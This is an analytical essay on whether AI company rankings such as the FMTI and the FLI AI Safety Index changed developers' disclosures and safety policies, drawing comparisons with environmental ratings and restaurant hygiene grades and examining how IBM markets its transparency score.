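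Press coverage puts pressure on a company mostly through the people who read it. Both the FMTI and the FLI index have received coverage, but a story about a score tends to be milder than one about an exposed secret. In an extreme example of the second kind, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens on three evenings in November 1997. Inspectors had been recording those conditions for years without much public interest, but a month after the broadcasts, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene grades.

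Lawmakers have used the FMTI more directly. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition was incorporated into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is the index team's own account of its influence, and the US bill is only a proposal. But it suggests that a ranking can matter even if no customer reads it, because legislators need someone to specify what "transparency" means, and a list of 100 questions with example answers saves them much of that work.

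This kind of pressure falls on the whole industry, not just the companies at the bottom. A disclosure law applies to IBM, despite its high score, as well as to xAI. IBM's disclosures also make it harder for its competitors to tell legislators that such disclosures are impossible. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Regulation may have caused the difference, or companies with better documents may have found it easier to sign.

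### Do large companies aim for the middle?

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Their evidence is that five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, ranked close together near the middle of a list of 13 companies. Anthropic came fourth, Google fifth, Amazon sixth, OpenAI seventh and Meta ninth, with DeepSeek in eighth place.

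If the order were random, all five companies would place between fourth and ninth less than 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the case against chance, because a cluster at the top or bottom would have seemed just as striking, but a cluster this tight anywhere in the table would still occur only about 3% of the time. So the five companies probably have something in common, though not necessarily a wish to finish in the middle.

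The first half of the suggestion has some support. Four of the five volunteered to write reports, and Anthropic discussed the researchers' draft at length, which suggests that these companies care how they score. Microsoft, which helped to found the forum, declined to take part, so it got no score and avoided the risk of a low one. But other large companies behaved differently. IBM came first, Alibaba tenth and xAI joint last. In the 2023 edition, Meta and OpenAI were well above the average and Amazon well below it, so any settled preference these companies have for the middle must be recent.

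Similar circumstances could produce the same pattern without any company aiming for it. All five companies have large legal departments, sell to cautious customers and deal with regulators in several countries, so they need much the same documents anyway. They also have similar reasons to withhold information about data and computing power. A company that published the documents it needed and left out the ones its lawyers feared might well score about 40.

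The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores fits this explanation. Anthropic earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI did. The other two were for OpenAI's scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data. A large overlap is expected because indicators differ greatly in difficulty, but this one suggests that the two companies find the same things easy to disclose. They may also copy each other or learn from the same colleagues in the industry.

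Countersignalling could explain why the companies do not seek the top. OpenAI and Google are famous, and customers can try their models in a few minutes, so a high transparency score would add little to what people already think of them. Writer and AI21 Labs are less well known and have more to gain from finishing near the top of a respectable list. But countersignalling would not explain why the five stay off the bottom. The best restaurants in Maricopa County also differ from these companies, because they had earned an A from an inspector before they chose not to display it.

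The competing explanations imply different behavior in later editions. If the five companies are avoiding a low rank, they should disclose more when the companies below them improve. If they publish whatever is easy to disclose, their disclosures should change after a court ruling or a new law, but not after a rise in xAI's score. The second explanation seems more likely for now, because if the companies find the same things easy to disclose, that accounts for which points they earn as well as how many.

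### Evidence from other rated industries

KLD's environmental ratings allowed a much better test than the FMTI does. In 2001 and 2003, KLD expanded its coverage to many more American companies. It chose them because they belonged to certain stock indexes, not because of anything they had done, and they had no say. Chatterji and Toffel followed 653 firms from 1999 to 2004 and compared those KLD had begun to rate with those it had not. They took their figures for toxic chemical emissions from legally required reports.

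Firms with a poor first rating, meaning at least one environmental concern and no strengths, cut their emissions by 0.64 log points more than unrated firms. That is a relative fall of nearly half, but only about one-sixth of a standard deviation, because emissions vary so widely between firms. The poorly rated firms' rate of penalties for breaking environmental laws also fell by about 43% relative to unrated firms. Firms with mixed or good ratings changed no more than unrated ones.

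Only some of the poorly rated firms responded, and they seem to have been mainly those that could do so cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel split the sample by how much each firm polluted per dollar of revenue before the ratings began. Among firms that polluted more than was typical for their industry, a poor rating was associated with a fall of 0.74 log points in emissions. Among cleaner firms, there was no clear effect. Their explanation is that dirty firms could make cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks, while cleaner ones would have needed expensive new equipment.

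Sharkey and Bromley used the same ratings to ask whether a firm also reacts when KLD rates its competitors. Their smaller sample covered 252 firms between 2000 and 2004, and they identified competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings. When the share of a firm's competitors with a rating rose by one percentage point, the firm's emissions were about 6.6% lower.

That figure is too large to take literally, since a ten-point rise would halve emissions. The share of rated firms rose steadily while emissions were falling anyway, and although Sharkey and Bromley allowed for a general trend, they may not have removed all of its influence. They also did not assign competitors at random. The differences between groups of firms are more useful than the overall size of the effect.

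Firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings responded to rated competitors in all industries, but poorly rated firms responded only in highly competitive or heavily regulated ones. Unrated firms did not respond on average, but those in heavily regulated industries did, perhaps because they expected to be rated next. Chicago Booth Review (2015) reports the researchers' conclusion that ratings work best alongside regulation and should not replace it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparisons within a fairly small sample.

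A good rating can even make a company behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* summarises Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos's study of KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s. KLD called a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and hoped this would encourage the others to give more. The others did not respond, and the companies KLD had called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

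Lewis and Carlos argue that the fall in giving was not just a return to normal after unusually generous years, because the gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the ratings. They suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money, and they found that analysts and institutional investors eventually penalised companies with favourable ratings. Another possibility is that companies learned from the rating how much they needed to give. Average giving fell to roughly the level at which KLD still counted a company as generous, which fits this explanation, although an average does not show how many companies stopped just above that level.

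A well-known study of a public rating is about restaurants. In January 1998, inspectors in Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant a card with a letter grade, and a growing number of cities in the county required restaurants to display it in the window. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used inspection results and confidential tax records to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and hygiene scores rose by about 5%.

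Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which made the study popular with people who wanted similar grades elsewhere. This result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak ended. They found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

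Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The comparison within Southern California is more relevant because the outbreak hit that region, so the critics have the stronger argument.

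Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings. The rise in revenue for restaurants with an A is still good evidence that customers react to a grade they can see, but the higher hygiene scores are now harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, and they used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner. Without that evidence, the scores might have risen partly because inspectors graded more leniently.

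### Which of these conditions apply to AI

The table compares the circumstances that seem to have mattered in these industries with those of the AI rankings.

| Condition | Other industries | AI rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot opt out | KLD and the Los Angeles inspectors did not ask permission | Partly shared: the FLI index grades companies that ignore its survey, but ten companies that the FMTI team contacted got no score |
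| The audience sees the rating when it chooses | Cards in restaurant windows; scores on Yelp | Mostly lacking |
| Low-rated companies can improve cheaply | Dirtier firms could fix leaks and cut waste | Shared for policies and documentation, but not for training data |
| Competition or regulation is strong | Poorly rated firms responded to rated competitors only with one or the other | Shared: competition is fierce, and the EU and California have passed laws on advanced AI |
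| The audience agrees that the conduct is good | Clean kitchens, yes; corporate charity, not always | Disputed for many disclosures |
| Evidence of results exists apart from the rating | Legally required emissions reports; hospital records | Mostly lacking |

Competition probably helps less in AI than the table suggests. In a competitive market, customers can easily leave a badly rated company. But an AI developer that describes its training data may help its competitors, whereas a paper mill that cuts its waste reveals little that other mills can use. Competition therefore gives AI developers a reason to withhold information as well as a reason to disclose it.

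The easiest improvements may also be less valuable in AI. A factory that stops a leak releases less poison, even if its manager only wanted a better rating. An AI company that adds a missing section to its usage policy has also done something useful, but because the FMTI weights its indicators equally, the improvement may look bigger than it is. KLD's ratings were crude too, with only 14 yes-or-no items on the environment, but Chatterji and Toffel could measure results by emissions instead of ratings.

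Their comparison would be hard to repeat for AI companies. They had data on hundreds of firms, and KLD chose which ones to rate for reasons unrelated to how the firms behaved. The FMTI scored only 13 companies in 2025, and several of the unscored companies had declined to take part. If the scored companies later disclosed more than the others, the ranking might have caused it, or they might have been more open from the start.

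## What AI companies did after they were ranked

AI rankings have no comparison as good as the one for KLD's ratings, so the best evidence is what the same companies did from one edition of a ranking to the next. The FMTI has come out three times and the FLI index four times. Average scores in both rose at first and then fell, but much of the FMTI's rise and fall came from changes in its method and in the companies it scored.

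### The rise of 2024

The average FMTI score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding points, but changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman et al., *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024).

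A change like this can raise scores without any company becoming more open, because a company knows better than outsiders where to find its documents. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recorded which answers were new to the public. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without that information, the average would have been about 44. So about two thirds of the 21-point rise came from new disclosure, and the rest came from more complete evidence, newer models and a different group of companies.

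Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs wrote its first model card for Jurassic-2, and Writer revealed that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Six companies gave new figures on computing power. But the largest group of new answers was about the people who write and label training data, and three companies stated only that they had employed no outside workers to do this. The average score for that topic rose from 17% to 50%. Without those three companies, it would have been 36%.

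Access to training data, by contrast, fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the legal risk of releasing data sets that may contain copyrighted or private material. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said that copyright law required it to delete its training data after use, so it could not share the data.

Three companies received the same invitation from the researchers and each entered the same model as the year before, which makes their scores unusually easy to compare. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta gained 6 and OpenAI gained 1. OpenAI changed only one answer, explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

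### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The 2025 average was just under 41, and Stanford HAI announced it under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". It is hard to compare with the earlier average because both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team had rewritten, split or merged the other 36.

Five of the companies in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025. They had averaged about 63 points, and one of them, the research collaboration BigCode, had come first with 85. The four companies that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The overall average fell by 17 points, and this change in which companies were included accounts for about 11 of them.

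The table covers the nine companies that the team scored in both years, using figures from Wan and colleagues and the 2024 edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
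| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

Seven of the nine companies' scores fell, by an average of almost 15 points, while IBM's and Writer's rose. Two of those that fell, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's scored model also changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, to the closed Medium 3. The seven companies that wrote reports both times averaged 56 points in 2024 and 54 in 2025. That comparison slightly understates the industry's decline, because it excludes companies that stopped writing reports, and they may well have become less willing to disclose.

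The 2025 test was also harder in several places. Bommasani and colleagues say they usually rounded half-points up in 2024, and very vague answers could earn points on some of the old questions. But the new rule for information held by suppliers and customers made some points easier to earn. Nobody has rescored the 2024 answers under the 2025 rules, so the stricter questions alone could explain a six-point fall in the average.

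Comparing individual answers gives better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025, it disclosed none of these for its newer Jamba model, and it referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes for environmental information. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computers, but it named no supplier in 2025. It had also described how it warns, suspends and bans people who break its usage policy, but its document on the newer o3 model contains little about enforcement.

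Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, but it published no technical report on Llama 4. It also stopped saying how many processors it had used, although it gave the total processor time.

These losses differ in importance. Most people who followed the industry already knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Meta's total for processor time is enough to estimate the computing power roughly. AI21 Labs did not disclose the size of its data, which is a greater loss because no outsider can work out that size. Each company disclosed less about a new model and did not withdraw what it had said about an old one, but buyers mostly want to know about the new model.

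IBM, by contrast, gained 12 points on inputs, 6 on the model and 13 on what happens after release. Its lead over Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 a year later, so industry-wide pressures cannot explain what either company did. Writer's rise is less impressive than IBM's, since 11 of the 16 points it gained came from questions about what happens after release, where the more generous rule on missing information helps companies that sell to businesses.

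The six companies with scores in all three years averaged about 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the overall 2025 average as a return to the level of 2023, which is too pessimistic for these six. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the lowest scores of the six in 2023, gained 41 and 27 points over the two years, while Meta and OpenAI, which had the highest, lost 23 and 13. This resembles the KLD result, in which poorly rated firms improved most. But unusually low and high scores tend to move towards the average anyway, especially when researchers missed documents in the first round.

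### Companies that stopped taking part

Participation fell more clearly than transparency did. Seven companies wrote reports in 2025, half as many as the year before, even though the team had approached more companies. All seven had taken part before.

Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply. The companies that declined were 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. One reason companies gave was a lack of time, which is plausible because the 2025 questions asked for details such as the five largest sources of each type of data. Companies had only weeks to collect the answers from different departments and clear them for publication.

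Microsoft scored near the average in 2024, so a bad score does not seem to be why it left the index. Inflection, one of the three lowest scorers of 2023, refused to take part the next time, so the FMTI could no longer measure whether it responded to its low score. The other two low scorers, AI21 Labs and Amazon, stayed and improved a great deal. A ranking that loses some of its worst performers will tend to overstate how much it helps the rest.

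### Four editions of the FLI index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition of the FLI index, covered six companies. The table shows when each of them answered the institute's survey. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.10 and overtook Google DeepMind.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Editions in which it answered the survey |
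|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | The last two |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | The last three |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | The last two |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | The last one |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | All four |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | The first three |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.63 | |

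The six companies gained about half a point in the first year and lost about a tenth of a point in the following seven months. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 35 and then added two, and only four of the seven reviewers from 2024 were on the panel in 2026, so the small fall may not reflect any change in the companies. OpenAI's rise of nearly a full point is probably too large to be explained by who was on the panel.

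OpenAI refused to support the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Only xAI and Z.ai properly answered the institute, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta just pointed it to material they had already published. A company that did not engage lost one grade step in the transparency domain, which lowered its overall score by at most 0.07 points. By July 2025 OpenAI had begun to take part, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai as the three companies that responded. The institute gave OpenAI's thorough answers as one reason for ranking it above Google DeepMind.

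Google DeepMind and Anthropic both answered the next survey. The timing suggests Google DeepMind may have disliked falling behind a rival, since answering was an easy way to do better. But Anthropic began answering in the same edition, even though it was already in first place. The survey also became easier to complete, shrinking from 85 questions in 2024 to 35 in 2026.

The institute has emphasized these responses. Writing on its behalf, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part "for the first time". It was the first time five companies had answered the same survey, but three of them had answered earlier ones. In July 2026 the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with almost no interest at the start, and said, "It shows that they care." The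 share had fallen since December, from five of eight companies to five of nine.

Meta answered for the first time in July 2026, while xAI, which had answered before, did not. The institute gives no reason for xAI's silence. xAI's grades for information sharing and governance each fell by a full letter.

xAI's answers in 2024 had been remarkably frank. Asked about an internal audit team, the person filling in the form replied that he would "look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening". The company had no safety team yet, he wrote, though interviews were starting. It would write up protections for whistleblowers soon, and a safety framework was on the way. The reviewers failed xAI on governance but gave it a C for transparency, the joint highest grade in that domain and well above Anthropic's D+.

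The framework did appear, but as of July 2026 xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI may have done more in private, but it did not respond to the survey, so the reviewers could not tell.

### Whistleblowing policies and repeated advice

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). By December, Anthropic had described its policy in the survey and promised to publish it soon, and Google DeepMind had also shared details. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy as promised, so two of the nine companies had published theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs in other ways.

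Whistleblowing policies are probably the best evidence that the FLI index affected a specific policy. The institute asked about whistleblowing in its survey, praised OpenAI for publishing its policy, recorded Anthropic's promise to publish one, and checked whether Anthropic had done so. Publishing a policy also takes little effort once it is written. But OpenAI had already faced a dispute over its exit agreements in 2024, and California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic would have needed a policy that complied with the law whatever grade it got.

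In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave each company recommendations, which it presented as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". The table compares some of them with what the companies had done seven months later.

| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace loosely worded danger thresholds with measurable ones | The institute repeated the advice |
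| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable; align public positions with safety commitments | The institute repeated both points |
| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable; clarify who makes decisions | The institute repeated both points |
| Meta | Answer the survey; sign the EU code of practice; strengthen protection for whistleblowers | Answered the survey; did not sign; the institute repeated the third point |
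| xAI | Test for more dangers, more rigorously | The institute repeated the advice |
| Z.ai | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy | Published neither |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | Publish both documents; answer the survey | Did none of these |

The only recommendation in the table that a company plainly followed was to answer the institute's own survey. Seven months is a short time to rewrite a safety framework, and some companies reject parts of the advice. Measurable thresholds are also hard to set when nobody agrees on how to measure the danger. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not publish even a whistleblowing policy, which would have taken little more work than answering the survey.

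After coming last in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, since the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because a developer that releases its weights cannot supervise every use of them. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and other companies have both released weights and published frameworks.

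### The retreat from pause pledges

The most important change in the companies' policies since the rankings began was that four companies weakened their pledges to pause near a danger limit. They did so in different ways, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary. Since February 2026 it has promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the commitment made in earlier versions of its framework. They noted a similar retreat at Meta but gave little detail.

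The reasons companies give for not stopping alone mostly concern competition. A developer that stops alone gives up its lead, possibly to a less careful rival, and another developer may build the dangerous model anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support a pause too. But none of them has offered to go first, and all of them want several leading companies, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time and on terms that outsiders can verify.

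The argument is serious, because the public gains little if one company's pause merely moves the work to another. But the companies' conditions depend on each other. If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, both keep their word whether they stop together or never stop. Such a pledge restrains nobody until a third party, such as a government, gets both to act at once. The original promises to pause alone did not have this weakness, though a company that never intended to keep its promise also gave the public nothing.

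Competition also explains the retreat much better than the ranking does, since the reviewers condemned the retreat and wanted stricter pledges. Yet dropping its pledge did not stop Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from rising from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers credited Anthropic with a detailed framework and outside reviews, which evidently outweighed the lost pledge.

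The list of indicators may have contributed to the retreat. In 2024 the institute had a separate indicator for "conditional pauses", one of eight in the domain for safety frameworks. The 2026 edition has only four broad indicators in that domain, and none is specifically about pausing. Reviewers could still take the retreat into account, and at least one criticized it sharply, but a company that wanted to protect its grade would have had little reason to keep the promise.

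Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The first edition of the index had an indicator on military applications, the December 2025 edition had none, and the institute brought the subject back in July 2026. The index therefore put little steady pressure on the companies. Anthropic did refuse a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract. The index was presumably not the reason, since few companies would give up a defence contract over one indicator among 37.

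### Did the rankings cause any of these changes?

The clearest effect of the rankings is the information that companies disclosed for the first time in 2024. They put it in reports written for the FMTI or in documents they updated while the FMTI team was questioning them, so it is hard to believe that all of it would have appeared that spring anyway. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal procedures for the index. They also credit the 2025 edition with prompting new disclosures about protecting model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in that edition described their security measures, while the study of the White House commitments had found nothing public from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024. The two studies covered different companies and asked different questions, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement.

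A company that makes a disclosure of this kind may not repeat it in later years. AI21 Labs published its carbon emissions for the first time in 2024, during the FMTI process, but did not publish them for its next scored model. Its overall score is still far above its 2023 score, so it kept most of its gains.

A comparison between ranked and unranked companies would be stronger evidence. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea from research on facial recognition. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, those three systems had improved considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had gaps as large as those of the other three in 2017.

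The same comparison shows almost no difference for the FMTI. In 2024, the eight developers that the team had scored before averaged about 58 points, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5. Three of the six newcomers had released their weights, compared with three of the other eight. Developers with open weights tend to score higher, so the similar averages may hide a small benefit from having been ranked before. The newcomers also knew that the team would publish their scores and had written reports for that purpose. The result suggests that an earlier score made little difference, but the ranking as a whole may still have had an effect.

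The commitment that companies made in Seoul explains the spread of safety frameworks much better than the FLI grades do. In December 2024, Meta, xAI and Z.ai had no frameworks, and the FLI panel gave all three an F in that domain. Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft by March 2025, but the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul fell in February. Seven companies outside the FLI index, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, also had frameworks by March, while Z.ai, which was in the index, did not.

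Law is a more likely cause of the later revisions. The institute praises Google DeepMind for adding manipulation to the dangers in its framework, and Wan and colleagues note that the EU code of practice names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The institute also says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The reviewers linked Meta's more serious attitude towards risk to a change of leadership.

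None of the companies seems to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a grade. Some developers told the FMTI team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, and others said they tell their customers much more than they tell the public. In those cases the pressure came from buyers, and the index gave companies a standard format for responding. Tegmark told Axios that the FLI survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he runs the survey and named no company or decision.

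Interviews could help settle whether rankings changed what companies did. Bommasani and colleagues cite Lauren Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which scored 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the group's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. A similar study of AI companies would be more useful than another year of scores, particularly if it included Microsoft and others that have left the rankings.

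The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, with newer papers and more companies added, as evidence for the existential safety grades in its own ranking. This gave Stein-Perlman's work a larger audience than a one-person website could reach, but it is not evidence that any company did more safety research as a result.

The rankings are an implausible cause of the declines, except perhaps where companies stopped writing reports to avoid the work. Competition and lawsuits are likelier causes, and Wan and colleagues link the declines to the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. Tegmark gives a similar explanation. He told Fortune (2025) that without regulation, the race between companies overrides safety. In a Future of Life Institute statement after the July 2025 edition, he had said that self-regulation "simply isn't working",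 so he evidently doesn't expect grades alone to be enough.

After the next FMTI, it will be even harder to tell whether the ranking led companies to disclose more. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2026. The FMTI team wrote its 2025 questions about data to match the official template for that summary, so Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise. If they do, new disclosures about computing power, costs or the overlap between training data and test questions would be better evidence of the ranking's effect, because the summary does not cover those topics.

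## How a good score becomes marketing

A company can benefit from a ranking without changing its conduct, by advertising its score. The FMTI is well suited to this because researchers turn a company's answers to 100 questions about itself into a single number, which the marketing department can present as Stanford's judgment of the product. This isn't improper, but customers may take the score to mean that they can trust the company, when it shows that the company published a lot.

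### What IBM has made of its score

IBM has advertised its FMTI results since 2024. That May, IBM (2024) announced that its Granite large language model (LLM) was "one of the most transparent LLMs in the world". Granite had scored 64 points, six above the average. CIO Dive reported that the leading model, StarCoder, had scored 85. IBM's claim was defensible but generous, since the ranking covered only 14 developers.

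GovTech's *IBM's Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*, a promotional article for government buyers, opened with Granite's 100% scores in several categories. At the time, the index divided its 100 questions into 23 categories, typically with four or five questions each, so a model could get perfect scores in a few categories and still have a modest total.

IBM did much better in the 2025 edition, and its claims grew too. On 9 December 2025, IBM Research ran the headline "IBM Granite tops Stanford's list as the world's most transparent model". Granite did top the list, but the index cannot show which model is the world's most transparent because it covered only 13 companies. Ten others had declined or not replied, and the team leaves out universities and nonprofits. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the weights, training data and training code of its OLMo models,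 and might well have beaten IBM on some of the questions about data.

The title of IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* goes furthest beyond what the score shows. The article correctly reports the score and the 23-point lead over the next company. It is also open about the commercial purpose, calling transparency one of Granite's selling points and the score one of several "further credentials to back up the sales pitch". But it ends by telling businesses they can depend on Granite models "whatever their business needs", although no FMTI indicator tests whether a model is dependable.

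IBM earned the point for evaluating risks by publishing Granite's results on ATTAQ, a set of hostile questions compiled by its own researchers. Wan and colleagues reproduce the scores, which run from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM deserves the point, since few companies publish anything so specific. But a model that scored 0.30 would also have earned it, because the point is for publishing the results at launch. The other main rankings, the FLI index and SaferAI's, don't assess the results either, because they don't cover IBM.

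IBM also uses the score to sell models that the researchers never assessed. The score is for Granite 3.3 and is based partly on figures for Granite 3.0. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* mentions the "number one spot" while presenting Granite 4.0. IBM's announcement about an assessment by the consultancy Gartner praises Granite 4.0's efficiency and then cites the 95%. The product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, lists the top ranking among the reasons to trust Granite and now includes instructions for version 5.0. The newer models may be just as well documented. With Granite 4.0, IBM released details of the model and its data sets in a machine-readable format, which goes beyond what the index asks for. But a buyer of Granite 5.0 would have to look up the index to learn that the score belongs to an older model.

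The same page advertises that Granite qualifies as a "Class III Open Model" under a Linux Foundation framework, "an achievement not met by many model providers". Class III is the lowest of the framework's three classes. The claim is accurate, and many well-known models would not reach even that class, but a reader who doesn't know the framework could easily assume Class III is the highest.

### Checking the marketing against the disclosures

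IBM discloses enough detail for readers to check its advertising. The article on responsible AI says that IBM's researchers "avoided copyrighted content" when they collected training data. But IBM names FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline as its two largest public data sets in Stanford CRFM's report on the company. Both contain text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, most of which are under copyright. IBM may mean that it avoided pirated material, since the report describes a blocklist of sites known to share it. That would be a good practice, but a narrower one than the article claims.

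The article also says that IBM worked with two outside firms, DataForce and Defined.ai, to collect safety data and more varied examples, because "if you need more diverse examples, you need a human". In its FMTI report, however, IBM said it had acquired no new human-generated data. Both statements may be true, because the article says that the people at Defined.ai produced data for small add-ons to Granite, and the rest of the work may have come after version 3.3. But the article also says that Defined.ai's examples fed the system that generates Granite's training data, so IBM ought to explain how the two accounts fit together, although a company that disclosed less would not have faced the question.

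### Answers that follow the template

Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the FMTI team's examples, and some copy the wording too. According to the template, a company might be unable to describe its payments to some suppliers "due to contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure", and IBM uses the same phrase about one of its suppliers. Both IBM and the template's imaginary company train on text that is 80% English.

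This proves that IBM wrote its answers with the scoring in mind, but not that the answers are false. Some details suggest that IBM did more than fill in the template. The team asked for every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and IBM also listed five smaller ones, down to Arabic at 0.19%. The template's example of data processing includes removing material that overlaps with test questions. IBM did not include this among its eight steps, although copying it would have been easy and would have made the company look better.

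The other six companies that wrote reports received the same examples as IBM. But a company that publishes the same facts in a technical paper, in a different format, could lose points that IBM gained by following instructions. Some of IBM's points also come from its business model. It received five of its 12 points for data acquisition because it says it does not train on customers' prompts (two points) or acquire new data from human workers (three). These effects are far too small to explain IBM's lead, but they make its exact score of 95 a poor choice for advertising.

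### Selling trust without a ranking

Writer came second in the 2025 FMTI and seems to make much less of it. On its research page, *Advancing AI for the enterprise*, Writer promises "scalable, reliable, and transparent" technology but doesn't mention the index, although the page lists work from as late as July 2026. Writer did publicize its high scores on HELM, the model tests run at Stanford, in 2023, and said that they reinforced its model's "transparency and accuracy". HELM tests what models can do, so a good result is evidence of accuracy, but a company could get one while disclosing nothing about how it built the model.

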